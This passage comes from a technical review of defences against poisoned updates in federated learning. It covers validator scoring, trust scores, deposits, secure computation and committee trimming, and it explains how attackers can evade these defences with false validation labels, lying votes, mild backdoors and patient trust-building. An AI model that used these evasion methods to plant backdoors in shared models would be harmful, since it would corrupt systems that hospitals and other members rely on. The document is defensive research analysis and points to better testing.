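The researchers also designed two attacks by validators who know how FLShield works and can estimate what the honest validators will report. One attack searches for false reports that raise the scores of malicious models, lower those of honest models and stay close to the average honest report. It takes 1,000 optimisation steps and simulates FLShield to find the best balance between these aims. The other starts from true reports and makes the smallest changes that should move a malicious model into the accepted half, raising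 that model's score in its worst class and lowering the scores of honest models.

Neither had much effect. Against label flipping, FLShield still rejected every malicious update. When the malicious updates carried a backdoor with a split trigger, the attack with minimal changes reduced detection from 100% to 90% in the version of FLShield that clusters updates, and the backdoor worked on 2.5% of triggered pictures instead of 1.7%. Detection stayed at 100% in the other combinations.

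Both attacks changed only the reports and not the poisoned updates, so the lying validators had to hide a large gap between the scores of good and poisoned models. Suppose three of ten validators lie and the server averages all reports. If honest validators score a good model 0.22 above a poisoned one, each liar must lower the good model's score and raise the poisoned model's by about 0.37 to reverse the order. Those shifts are easy to spot if honest reports differ by only a few hundredths. If the attacker poisons more gently and the gap is 0.02, shifting each score by 0.033 is enough, and the filter may fail to distinguish that from ordinary disagreement.

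An attacker could therefore train a backdoor more slowly and use its validators to hide the small remaining effect. Kabir and colleagues did not try this combination and ran both attacks only on CIFAR-10. The defence had a small success against the backdoor, which had a narrower gap than label flipping, and this suggests that the combination would be a harder test.

### Updates that shift contribution scores

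Some federations also use scores to decide how much each member should earn. Attackers can distort these scores through the updates they send, even if every validator reports honestly. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, studied two such attacks on federations of five clients. They were concerned with groups of competing companies, such as the pharmaceutical firms that trained drug-discovery models together in the MELLODDY project.

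One common measure is leave-one-out, which compares the model trained by everyone with the model trained without one client:

score of client k = v(all clients) − v(all clients except k)

A client's score can be how much worse the model does on validation data without that client. Suppose the full model is 80% accurate, and 77% accurate without client B. B's score is then 3 points. If client A now sends an update that carries much the same information as B's, the model without B might reach 79%, and B's score would drop to 1 although B has done nothing different. The Shapley value instead averages a client's effect over all possible groups of other clients. It takes far more computation, so Pejo and colleagues used a fast approximation.

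In one attack, a client chose the update that maximised its own score. On IID census data, its approximate Shapley value in the third round roughly doubled and its leave-one-out score roughly tripled. The attack also tends to improve the global model on the validation data, and the researchers ask whether it counts as malicious. But the client is in effect training on the test examples, so part of the improvement the other members would be paying for may not carry over to new data.

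The other attack lowered a chosen rival's score while limiting the damage to the model. In the second round on IID clothing images, it cut the rival's leave-one-out score by 68% on average and its approximate Shapley value by 31%, though results varied widely between runs. The attack worked better on non-IID data, where a rival with distinctive examples is easier to single out. It also lowered the attacker's own score by more than the rival's. Repeating the attack round after round raised the global model's loss so much that ordinary monitoring would reveal the problem.

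Both attacks assume that the attacker knows the other clients' updates and the server's validation data. The attack that raised the attacker's own score needed the whole validation set, so keeping the set private should make it much harder. The attack on a rival worked with only 1% to 3% of the set, so a client whose own data resemble the validation data might be able to carry it out without access to the set, but the researchers leave that question open.

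*Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) addresses a simpler form of cheating, in which clients help compute their own scores and can inflate them. It scores each client using only the other clients' evaluations. A client then gains nothing directly by lying about itself, but it may still have reason to lie about its rivals.

### Penalties and trust scores

Some systems try to deter lying by penalising validators. *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) requires each validator to deposit tokens before it votes. Validators test the combined model on private data and vote against it if its score has fallen by more than 5% since the last round. The majority decides, and those who voted with it share the deposits of those who did not. A client that runs out of tokens has to leave.

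The paper includes a theorem that dishonest voting is unprofitable on average. If liars are the minority, each loses its deposit, and if they are the majority, they divide the honest voters' deposits. The proof assumes that every share of liars from 0% to 100% is equally likely, which gives an average loss of 0.31 deposits per dishonest vote. In a simulation, validators who always lied lost their 64 starting tokens within about 40 rounds.

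The theorem covers only gains and losses in tokens, but an attacker who expects to profit from a backdoor in a credit model may accept losing deposits as a business cost. If the deposit is 8 tokens, an attacker with 64 tokens can lose eight votes, and can earn some tokens back by voting honestly in between. Colluding clients who know the size of the panel can also vote honestly until they hold a majority and lie only then, in which case the honest validators would lose their deposits in that round.

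After proving the theorem, Dong and colleagues assume in their main experiments that malicious clients poison their updates but vote honestly. With 40% of clients malicious, performance was 0.955 with the defence and 0.709 without it, but these results don't show how well the defence works when validators lie. The penalty could also discourage honest votes. If a model fails on a children's hospital's patients but improves at nine other hospitals, the children's hospital would be penalised for reporting the failure and would do better to guess how the others will vote.

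The server can choose validators by their record instead of taking deposits. *FedBlock* (2024) tested backdoor attacks in which 10% to 30% of validators sent random or reversed scores. Performance got worse as the share of lying validators grew when anyone could validate, but when only clients with a trust score above one half could, false scores had no effect in the CIFAR-10 example and little effect elsewhere. Validators who send random scores or reverse every score soon disagree noticeably with the rest. A patient attacker could behave well for many rounds, then exploit the trust it has earned near the end of training, when a backdoor is most likely to last.

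If a client's trust score is based on the quality of its updates, the client can train honestly, keep a high score and lie only as a validator. The server should therefore keep separate records of how each client trains and how it votes.

### Votes that others can check

Abed and colleagues object to any private validation because nobody can check the evidence behind a vote. They compared their own method with VBFL, an earlier scheme in which validators measure the change in accuracy on private data and vote on it. In a simulated network of 20 clients with images of colon tissue and no attacker, VBFL excluded 10% of honest updates when the data were non-IID and 40% when they were IID. For the non-IID test, the researchers used a more lenient setting because the published one rejected almost every honest update.

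Honest validators make these errors, which leaves little margin for validators who lie. The results apply to one scheme, which retrains each update before testing it. FLShield did much better with class-by-class losses. Still, an operator should measure how often honest validators reject honest updates before choosing a threshold.

Abed and colleagues propose an alternative in which each validator compares an update with a few others it has received. The validator checks the size of the change in each layer and whether the update points in the opposite direction to the others. Clients publish the sizes before anyone sees the updates, so every member can recompute the size check and expose a validator who lied about it. Only someone who holds the updates can check the direction, so a rejected client can challenge the vote. The validator must then disclose the updates it used or leave the network.

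Members can check such votes because they do not depend on private examples, but the method can no longer test how a model behaves. With 4 of 20 clients malicious and non-IID data, it rejected more than 90% of updates with added noise or reversed signs, but none from an attack that stays close to the honest average. Those updates matched the general direction more closely than honest ones did, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 versus 0.23. They reduced accuracy only slightly at that share of attackers, and the researchers did not test backdoors.

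## Why secure computation does not stop false validation data

Suppose a poisoned model labels 60 of a validator's 100 pictures correctly. A dishonest validator who wants to help the model can report 90. The validator can also relabel 30 of the 40 pictures the model got wrong, using the model's own answers, and run the test again. The model then gets 90 right, and the validator reports this truthfully. A good model that labelled 85 of the pictures correctly under the original labels, including 25 of those 30, would get only about 60 right under the new ones.

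Secure hardware and cryptography can stop a validator from reporting a number that the test did not produce. They do not check whether the labels in the validation data are correct, so a test computed correctly on false labels still gives a false score.

### What hardware and proofs can establish

In CrowdGuard, Rieger and colleagues have each client test the other clients' models inside an enclave, a part of the processor that other programs on the same machine cannot read or alter. Before the server sends any models, the enclave must prove that it is running the agreed program. The client therefore cannot copy the other clients' models or swap the program for one that always approves an accomplice's update.

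Each client loads its own validation data, and Rieger and colleagues accept that a malicious client can feed its enclave manipulated examples. The hardware keeps the models confidential but does not guarantee honest votes. To deal with false votes, the server treats each client's votes on all the models as one list, sorts the lists into two groups by similarity and discards the smaller group. It then adopts the list that occurs most often in the larger group.

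Suppose 11 honest and 9 malicious clients judge 20 models. If the malicious clients reverse every vote, the server discards their nine lists as the smaller group. If they vote correctly on every model but one, the server may keep their lists, but the honest list still outnumbers theirs 11 to 9. This majority depends on the honest clients casting identical votes. CrowdGuard's honest validators rarely erred in the tests, but if each misjudged each model 5% of the time, only about four of the eleven would send a fully correct list, and nine matching false lists could then win.

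A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement about private data is true without revealing the data. A client can use one to prove that its update is within the permitted length. In principle, a validator could publish a fingerprint of its validation set before training and later prove, for example, that a model's predictions match the labels on 90 of the set's 100 examples. This would prevent the validator from inventing a score or switching to a different set, but the validator could still have chosen false labels before publishing the fingerprint.

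According to Choi and colleagues, the proofs used in federated learning mostly check simple limits, such as the length of an update, and each proof concerns a single client's input. Testing client A's model on client B's examples involves private inputs from both clients, and neither should see the other's. Abed and colleagues add that proof that a client did its training does not show whether the data was genuine or corrupted.

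Signing the data would only partly help. A hospital's scanner could sign each image to show where it came from, but the diagnosis attached to it would still be somebody's judgement.

### SLVR: testing models that nobody can see

Secure multiparty computation lets several computers calculate with numbers that none of them can see. A client might share the number 0.80 among three computers by sending them 5.13, −2.71 and −1.62, which add up to 0.80. No single share reveals the number. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so that each share looks completely random. To add two shared numbers, each computer adds its own shares. Multiplication requires messages between the computers, and running a neural network takes many multiplications.

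Choi and colleagues built their defence, SLVR, on this technique. The computers may be servers run by different organisations, and fewer than half of them may be dishonest. If m is the number of malicious clients the operator expects, a round runs as follows:

1. Each client splits its update and a small random sample of its training examples into shares, and sends the shares to the computers.
2. For each client, the computers draw a random committee of 2m + 1 clients. With 10 malicious clients among 100, a committee has 21 members, so the honest ones are always in the majority.
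3. The computers add the client's update to the global model and test the result on each committee member's examples. The score is the new model's accuracy minus the old global model's.
4. They sort the 21 scores, drop the five highest and the five lowest, and average the other 11.
5. They rank all 100 updates by this average and keep the best 90. They also drop any update that is much longer than the median one.
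6. They add up the remaining updates and reveal only the total.

Nobody learns the scores or which updates passed. The committee members cannot misreport scores because they only supply examples. A malicious member can still supply false examples, such as pictures of dogs labelled "cat", and secret sharing prevents anyone else from seeing the pictures and noticing the wrong labels.

### The most extreme false scores

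Choi and colleagues tested SLVR against an attacker whose validation data give every malicious update the highest possible score, +1, and every honest update the lowest, −1. They let the attacker set these scores directly instead of constructing data that would produce them.

No real validation set could give one update a score of +1 and another a score of −1, because the old global model would have to get every example wrong for the first score and every example right for the second. An attacker can still achieve about half of this difference by collecting ten inputs on which its poisoned model disagrees with the old one and labelling them with the poisoned model's answers. The poisoned update then scores +1, while honest updates score about 0 because they change few answers in a single round.

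The paper also offers a proof that no other manipulation of the validation data does more harm. Scores of +1 and −1 can never lower a malicious update's rank, so any malicious update accepted under a milder manipulation is also accepted under this one.

The proof correctly shows that the extreme attack is the best way to get a particular malicious update accepted, but it does not establish that the attack is the best way to damage the model. The new global model also depends on which honest updates the server keeps, and the proof does not consider this. For example, an attacker who wants to exclude a children's hospital would do best to give that hospital −1 and everyone else +1. If the attacker gives −1 to all honest clients, they move down together and the hospital may keep its place.

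### When trimming fails

Dropping extreme scores protects the average only if the committee has few malicious members. Suppose that honest data give a poisoned update a score of −0.20, and that all 10 malicious clients sit on its committee of 21. The scores are then ten of +1 and eleven of −0.20. Dropping five at each end leaves five of +1 and six of −0.20, and their average is

(5 × 1 + 6 × −0.20) / 11 ≈ 0.35

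The honest members are in the majority, but the computers drop only five scores at each end, and there are ten false ones. The next table gives the averages for other committees, along with those for a good update that honest data score at 0.02:

| Malicious members out of 21 | Chance | Average for the poisoned update | Average for the good update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 99.5% | −0.20 | 0.02 |
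| 6 | 0.47% | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| 7 | 0.05% | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| 10 | 1 in 49 million | 0.35 | −0.44 |

A random committee has six or more malicious clients about 0.5% of the time. Each of the 100 clients has its own committee, so on average one such committee appears about every two rounds.

Doubling the number of malicious clients makes false scores far more effective. When 20 of the 100 clients are malicious, a committee has 41 members and the computers drop the ten highest and ten lowest scores. The average committee has 8.2 malicious members, much closer to the limit of ten, and about 12% of committees have more than ten.

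The operator also has to guess the number of malicious clients. If it expects 10 and there are 20, about 21% of committees have six or more malicious members. Even with perfect scores, the server would discard only 10 updates and accept at least 10 malicious ones, unless the limit on length excluded them.

The median would be safer here. Taking it amounts to dropping the ten highest and ten lowest of the 21 scores, which would leave the poisoned update at −0.20 even with all 10 malicious clients on the committee. Choi and colleagues chose the trimmed mean for numerical stability. If each member supplies only ten examples, its score moves in steps of 0.1, and the median would probably often be exactly 0 for both good and poisoned updates. An operator using the median should therefore ask each client for more examples.

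### Results and running costs

The main experiments had 100 clients with non-IID data, 10 of them malicious, and ran for 500 rounds. Choi and colleagues compared SLVR with four rules that limit the length or direction of updates. The adaptive attack against SLVR combined poisoned updates with the extreme false scores. These are the final accuracies:

| Dataset | SLVR, simple attacks | SLVR, adaptive attack | Limits on length or direction, adaptive attack |
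|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% to 98% | 97% | 45% to 97% |
| Clothing | 87% | 83% | 58% to 80% |
| House numbers | 87% to 93% | 84% | 19% to 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77% to 78% | 73% | 12% to 29% |

With 20 malicious clients and 1,000 rounds, SLVR's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 72%. None of the rival rules used public data to test accuracy, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy.

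The researchers measured running times separately, on a laptop that simulated three computers. Each client supplied ten examples. These are the times for one round with 20 clients if the steps run one after another:

| Model | Local network | Wide-area network | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 60,000 parameters | 25 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 0.15 GB |
| Larger, 11 million parameters | 13 minutes | 72 minutes | 11.7 GB |

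At these speeds, 500 rounds with the larger model would take almost five days on a local network and 25 days on a wide-area one. A federation of 100 clients would need longer, because the computers would have to test more pairings of a model with a validation set. There are 100 pairings with 20 clients and committees of five, but 2,100 with 100 clients and committees of 21. Better hardware would help, since the computers can test many pairings at once. The timings also assume that all three computers follow the protocol, and protecting against ones that do not would take more time.

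A second version of SLVR takes about half as long as the accuracy check because it scores a model by its confidence, which is the average probability the model assigns to its top prediction. The score doesn't use labels, so false labels don't affect it. This version did as well as the accuracy version under the adaptive attack.

However, confidence is easy to fake. If a model's final scores are 2 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", it gives "cat" a probability of 73%. Multiplying both scores by ten raises this to more than 99.99% without changing the answer. A malicious client could do this by scaling up the last layer of its model, as far as the limit on length allows. The adaptive attack in the paper looked for updates that kept accuracy high and did not try to inflate confidence.

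SLVR collects fresh examples in every round, so the test can follow changes in the clients' data. In one experiment, 100 clients began with handwritten digits, and groups of 20 then switched to photographs of house numbers. Limits based on the old data rejected every update from the clients who had switched, while SLVR adapted. The researchers had switched off SLVR's limit on length, however, so the experiment does not show that the method stays secure while adapting. Fresh examples also let an attacker write new false labels to suit each poisoned update. Making clients fix their examples in advance would limit this tailoring, but the test would become outdated.

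### Honest validators with poisoned data

An honest client's validation examples can be poisoned too, especially in SLVR, which draws them at random from the client's training data.

Suppose that a share q of a validator's dog pictures carry the label "cat", and that a poisoned model mistakes a share p of all dogs for cats. A good model that recognises every dog will appear to get 1 − q of the pictures right. The poisoned model will appear to get (1 − q)(1 − p) + qp right, since it now earns credit for mistakes that match the false labels. The difference between them is

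p · (1 − 2q)

If 30% of the labels are false, a poisoned model that misses half of all dogs scores only 20 percentage points below the good model, instead of 50. When half the labels are false, the two models score the same, and above that the poisoned model scores higher.

An attacker needs to falsify much less validation data to get a backdoored model approved. If 5% of the validator's examples contain the trigger and carry the attacker's label, a clean model gets nearly all of them wrong and a backdoored model gets them right, so the backdoored model scores about 5 percentage points higher. The same examples with correct labels would expose the backdoor.

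Suppose six of ten hospitals downloaded the same poisoned collection of images. The median score then favours the backdoored model by about 5 points, even though all ten are honest and computed their scores correctly. Defences that assume an honest majority actually need most clients to have clean data, which is a stronger condition than honesty.

Honest clients can check their validation sets by hand because the sets are small. FLShield needs 10 to 30 examples per class, so a validator with ten classes has at most 300 images to check. The validator should also take these images from a different source than its training data, such as a set of images with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses.

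### Evidence that other clients can check

Two methods from 2026 give up private validation data so that others can check a validator's work. One is PoCQ, the scheme by Abed and colleagues in which validators compare updates with one another. A public rule assigns each client four to six validators. Every client publishes a fingerprint of its update and the size of the change in each layer, and sends the update itself only after all the others have published theirs. Clients therefore cannot adjust their updates after seeing the others', and validators cannot invent the sizes.

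This works well against crude lying. When Abed and colleagues had 3, 6 or 9 of 20 clients vote against every update they received, the network identified and removed all of them without removing any honest ones. Accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. The checks are also fast. A validator needed 0.125 seconds per round, compared with 1.53 seconds for one in VBFL, which retrains each update.

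But the evidence in PoCQ is the clients' updates, which an attacker can falsify too. When 8 of 20 clients reversed the direction of their updates, accuracy held at 77.6%. When 10 did, it fell to 13.2%, because the reversed updates had become the standard of comparison and the network rejected 96% of the honest ones. The attackers in this test did not cast false votes, and anyone who recomputed the honest validators' votes would have found them correct.

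*DICE* (Lin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which a customer, such as a medical institution, pays data owners to train a model and validators to test the updates. It uses validators because zero-knowledge proofs cannot directly assess a model's quality. The customer supplies one validation set for all validators, so honest validators who test the same update must get exactly the same result. Any disagreement therefore means that a validator made an error or lied.

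The validators publish their results in two steps, a method called commit and reveal, which BlockFLow also uses. Each validator first publishes a hash of its full result combined with its own address. It reveals the result only after the validators have agreed on the outcome. A lazy validator who copies another validator's hash gains nothing, because that hash was computed from the other validator's address.

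If validators disagree, a random committee votes on the result, and validators who submitted a wrong result lose part of their deposits. Lin and colleagues prove that the chance of adopting a wrong result can be less than one in a trillion if honest validators hold more than two-thirds of the deposits. This requires large committees, with about 1,360 votes on average under the proof's settings and one election per test. A validator with a large deposit can cast many of those votes.

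In this proof, a wrong result is one that does not follow from the agreed computation. If the customer's labels are false, all validators will agree on the same misleading score, and the guarantee still holds. The researchers reasonably assume that the customer has no reason to sabotage a model it is paying for, but the customer's data may still contain unnoticed poison.

The validation set in DICE is also no longer secret, so an attacker who controls both a validator and a data owner can optimise a poisoned update against it. Using commit and reveal with private validation sets would keep the examples secret, but honest results would differ between validators, so a false score would no longer stand out.

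### Attacking the updates and the scores together

An attacker who controls several clients can poison the updates of some and use the others to protect them. Abed and colleagues tested a version of this with four clients that sent poisoned updates and six that voted against everyone. The four poisoners alone reduced accuracy from 77.6% to 76.4%, and the six false voters alone reduced it to 76.8%. Together they reduced it to 67.7%.

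The network removed all six false voters, but it also suspended four honest clients, so the four poisoners made up 40% of the ten remaining clients. Part of the extra damage probably comes from having ten attackers instead of four or six. Even so, the losses from the two separate attacks add up to about 2 points, while the actual drop was almost 10.

SLVR's adaptive attack also combined poisoned updates with false scores, but it did not choose the updates to exploit those scores. The attacker pushed the model away from the direction of honest training only as far as the poisoned model remained as accurate on the attacker's own clean data as the better half of the honest models. An attacker who could count on scores of +1 from its accomplices would not need to stay within that limit. SLVR's accuracy of 73% is therefore not a reliable lower limit, although the paper describes its results as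 one.

False scores can get more poisoned updates accepted when the updates are mild. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and good updates score 0.02 on all honest validation data. The extreme false scores get about one of the 20 poisoned updates accepted per round if those updates are crude and score −0.20 on honest data, but about ten if they are mild and score −0.02.

False scores push about ten honest updates below −0.02 in each round. The server always discards 20 updates, so it discards these instead of poisoned ones. With only 10 malicious clients, the same mild attack gets one poisoned update accepted about every two rounds. False data that a client could actually construct gives +1 to poisoned updates and 0 to honest ones, and with it two or three of the 20 poisoned updates are accepted.

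Real scores vary much more than this calculation assumes, so a mild update would sometimes pass without any help. A mild update also does less harm when it is accepted, which may be why SLVR still did well with 20 malicious clients. But an attacker can benefit from a backdoor that hardly changes accuracy, and Choi and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy.

A test of such a defence should give one attacker control of both the updates and the validation data. The attacker should know the committee size, the trimming rule and how many updates the server keeps, and should send the most harmful update that its false scores can get accepted. It should also try to plant a backdoor and to exclude one particular honest client. Testers should repeat the test with more malicious clients than the operator expects.
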